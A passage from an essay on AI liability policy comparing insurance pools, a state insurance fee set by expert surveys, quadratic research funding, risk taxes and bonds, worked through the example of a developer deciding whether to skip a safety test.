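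The firm that skips the step would go bankrupt with or without the pool, so its expected loss stays at €50 million. The pool therefore deters it only if the other four firms stop it from skipping the step.

They would have some reason to try. In the earlier example, €250 million of the firm's gain came from customers it won from rivals. If all five firms skipped the test, those gains would cancel out and each would keep only the other €150 million. Without a pool, each would expect to pay €50 million in damages, so all five would be better off if nobody ran the test. A pool would raise each firm's expected payment to €250 million, because it would share the cost of the others' catastrophes, and all five would then be better off if everyone ran the test.

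But each firm would do better still if it alone skipped the test. To prevent that, the others would have to detect the omission and penalize it. If they had a 40% chance of detecting it, the penalty would have to be €875 million to offset the €350 million the firm would expect to gain. They could demand deposits from each other in advance, though courts in many countries refuse to enforce excessive penalties in contracts. They could also report the firm to the European Commission, but the fine couldn't exceed €300 million.

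Friedman wants the riskiest firms to owe the largest shares, with risk judged by a firm's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but none of them changes when a firm skips a test. Unless the regulator also counts the results of safety inspections, a firm would owe less for being smaller but not for being more careful.

Friedman also considers whether the pool should start paying before the responsible firm is bankrupt, for instance if that firm were close to a major safety breakthrough. That would weaken deterrence. If the firm had to pay only the first €10 billion, its expected loss from skipping the step would fall from €50 million to €10 million. He suggests treating the pool's payments as loans that the firm must repay, which would restore some of the lost deterrence.

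Secrecy would make it hard for AI companies to watch each other. A developer won't want a competitor to see how it trains its models, what they can do or when it plans to release them. Opening its systems to more people would also make theft more likely. Nuclear operators could share information more easily because many were local utilities that didn't compete for the same customers. An independent inspector could examine each firm and share only the safety findings, but the firms would then depend on that inspector's ability to spot a missing test.

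Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle. Friedman expects that American courts would allow genuine cooperation on safety, because they weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests adding an explicit exemption to the law to remove any doubt. However, the companies could use their meetings for other purposes. An agreement not to release untested models could become an agreement to delay new products or keep prices high. The five could also set requirements so expensive that no start-up could join them. A regulator could reduce these risks by attending the meetings and approving the agreements.

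The firms might also collude to hide evidence. Each would have to pay if a court held one of the others liable, so all five would benefit from keeping the cause of an accident secret. Something like this happened after Three Mile Island, when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing facts about both began to emerge. According to Trout, other plant owners then pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

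Private pools can work between competitors. Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals. But those firms can learn which members are careless because their losses occur fairly regularly, whereas AI developers would be pooling a loss that has never happened. A pool would still be worth having for victims' sake, but to work as a deterrent it would need outside inspectors and a regulator who could punish what they found.

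### Paying the state in advance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and charge them in advance. Any developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Governments usually help after disasters anyway, so the fee would make developers pay something for help they otherwise expect to be free.

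In the example, skipping the test adds a 0.1% chance of €1.95 trillion in harm that the firm can't pay for, so the fee for skipping it is €1.95 billion. The fee is due even if no disaster or near miss has happened. The firm would also expect to lose €50 million of its own, bringing the total to €2 billion, the full expected harm. It would run the test, because skipping it would gain only €400 million.

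Unlike fines for missing precautions, the fee also covers the risk that remains after the test. The firm would owe €3.9 billion for the remaining 0.2% chance of catastrophe, so it would cancel a release worth only €1 billion.

To estimate the risk, Trout would have a government agency put a cost on each type of disaster and survey experts every year about the probabilities. Developers would be among the experts because they know most about their own models. Since they would have a reason to understate the risk, he would pay all respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method invented by the psychologist Dražen Prelec.

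Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that a model is dangerous, but the experts predicted that only 20% would. Those who said "dangerous" earn a bonus, and those who said "safe" lose money because 70% gave that answer when the prediction was 80%. Experts have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to think their own view is more common than others expect. Someone who believes the model is dangerous should therefore expect "dangerous" to be more common than predicted.

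The method works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest, so Trout would make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers. He would also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that it couldn't lower the fee by lying. Its answers would still affect its rivals' fees, which would give it a reason not to join them in understating the risk but might also give it a reason to exaggerate.

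Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Every developer can use this research, so each would prefer that the others fund it. Developers would choose projects to support, and the state would add more to those with many contributors. He recommends a formula called quadratic financing, under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give €1 million, the project receives €16 million, including €12 million from the state. If one developer gives €4 million, the state adds nothing.

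This directs public money to research that several competitors find useful. It also rewards cheating, because the single developer could obtain the same €12 million by secretly giving its €4 million through four organisations. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need safeguards against this. Because there are so few developers, it would also be easy for them to agree to fund each other's projects.

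### Why the fee might be wrong

The survey method rewards experts for honest answers, whether or not those answers are accurate. Experts could also disagree so widely that the fee would depend on how the agency combined their answers. Suppose half of them put the added risk from skipping the step at 0.1% and half at 0.001%. The ordinary average is about 0.05%, which gives a fee of €985 million, enough to deter the firm. The geometric average, which people often use when estimates differ by large multiples, is 0.01%, which gives a fee of €195 million, too little to deter it.

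The agency can underestimate the added risk and still get the firm to run the test. The firm expects to lose €50 million in damages anyway, so any fee above €350 million would be enough, and an estimate as low as 0.018%, instead of 0.1%, would produce such a fee. The estimate of the remaining risk matters more because it determines whether the firm releases the model at all.

The fee also has to depend on what the firm does. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees because they depended only on a reactor's power. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question is about the likelihood of disaster from a model trained with a given amount of it. This fee would encourage developers to train smaller models, but a firm would pay the same whether or not it ran the test. Charging the example firm €1.95 billion more for skipping the test would require separate survey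 estimates for the model with and without it.

The firm could then skip the test and claim to have run it. It would pay the lower fee and keep its €400 million gain, so the state would still need inspections to catch the lie and fines to punish it. The law could make this harder by charging the higher fee to any firm that didn't prove it had run the test.

Political pressure could keep the fee too low. The US government has sold flood insurance since 1968, often at premiums too low to cover expected losses. Congress voted in 2012 to bring premiums closer to those losses, but after homeowners protested, it reversed or slowed many of the increases in 2014. In 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. AI developers are fewer than homeowners but much richer, and they could argue that high fees would help foreign competitors. An independent agency could resist some of this pressure,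 though legislators could still change its powers.

A fee that is too low subsidises the risk. If the agency charged the example firm €195 million instead of €1.95 billion, taxpayers would bear €1.755 billion of the expected harm. Taxpayers and victims already bear that risk without being paid, so even a low fee is an improvement if nothing else changes. But a formal promise of state cover might encourage investors and lenders to put more money into dangerous projects. The American terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout reports evidence that it made them less careful than insurers in similar programmes in other countries.

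### Taxes and bonds

The government could also charge the fee as a plain tax, with no obligation to compensate victims. Trout says that his scheme resembles a Pigouvian tax, which charges for the harm an activity imposes on others. A €1.95 billion tax would deter the example firm just as much as a €1.95 billion insurance fee.

A tax avoids the subsidy that a promise of cover might create, and it would suit a government that is unsure how much it could pay after a disaster. But it needs the same estimate of the risk. A simpler tax on sales or computing power would not need the estimate, but it would not reward the test either. The US has a fund of this kind for oil spills, financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. The fund helps victims, but the tax is the same for careful and careless companies.

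A bond is money that a company deposits before it releases a model and gets back if nothing goes wrong. If the example firm deposited €50 billion against a catastrophe, it could lose no more than it can already. The deposit would stop its owners from moving the money out of reach, but if the firm could earn 10% on the money elsewhere and the deposit earned 4%, the bond would cost it €3 billion a year.

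A bond for the missing precaution would be much cheaper. The firm would deposit €1 billion, giving up €60 million a year in earnings, and would lose the deposit if the regulator proved that it had skipped the test. At a 40% chance of punishment, skipping the test would cost the firm €400 million on average, plus the €50 million it expects to pay in damages. The bond is equivalent to a €1 billion fine, except that the regulator already holds the money, which is useful if the firm is foreign or might go bankrupt. A court might well treat the forfeited bond as a fine, so EU legislators would have to exempt it from the 3% cap.

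The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, which began requiring them from all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. Judson Boomhower found that some small companies with poor environmental records left the industry, and that pollution fell. The rule had little effect on the output of the largest producers, who could already pay for the damage they caused. In AI, bonds would probably also matter most for start-ups.

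The table compares the schemes for the €2 trillion catastrophe. It assumes that the insurer and the state estimate the risk correctly and know whether the firm ran the test.

| Scheme | Money available to victims | Expected cost to the firm of skipping the step |
|---|---|---|
| Damages alone | €50 billion | €50 million |
| €20 billion of extra insurance | €70 billion | €70 million |
| Pool of five firms | Up to €250 billion | €50 million, plus any penalty from rivals |
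| State cover with a fee | As much as the state can pay | €2 billion |
| Risk tax without state cover | €50 billion, plus any voluntary state aid | €2 billion |
| €1 billion bond for the test | €50 billion | €450 million |

### Losses that nobody can repay

The state can collect the right fee and still not have enough money when a disaster happens. If every release carried a 0.2% chance of the €2 trillion catastrophe, one release in 500 would cause it on average. The fees from 500 releases would add up to €1.95 trillion, but the catastrophe could come after the tenth, when the state had collected only €39 billion. It would have even less if it had spent the fees on research.

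A rich country could borrow the rest, as many did during the coronavirus pandemic, and repay it over decades. That spreads the loss over more people and more time, but the country is still poorer. Borrowing works best when a disaster hits one region or industry and the rest of the economy can support it. If the disaster damaged the whole economy, tax revenue would fall just as the claims arrived, and lenders might refuse to lend. A smaller country could run out of willing lenders much sooner, even if the developer were based abroad and had paid its fees to another government.

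Money also can't compensate people who have died, though a court can award money to their families. About half of the pandemic's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States was the value economists put on lost lives and damaged health. They base such values on what people will pay to avoid small risks, which is a reasonable way to decide how much to spend on prevention.

Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is human extinction. The state's promise to pay would then be worthless, and the fee would be purely a tax on taking the risk. The fee could still lead a developer to run a test or cancel a release, but only if it were due before the release.
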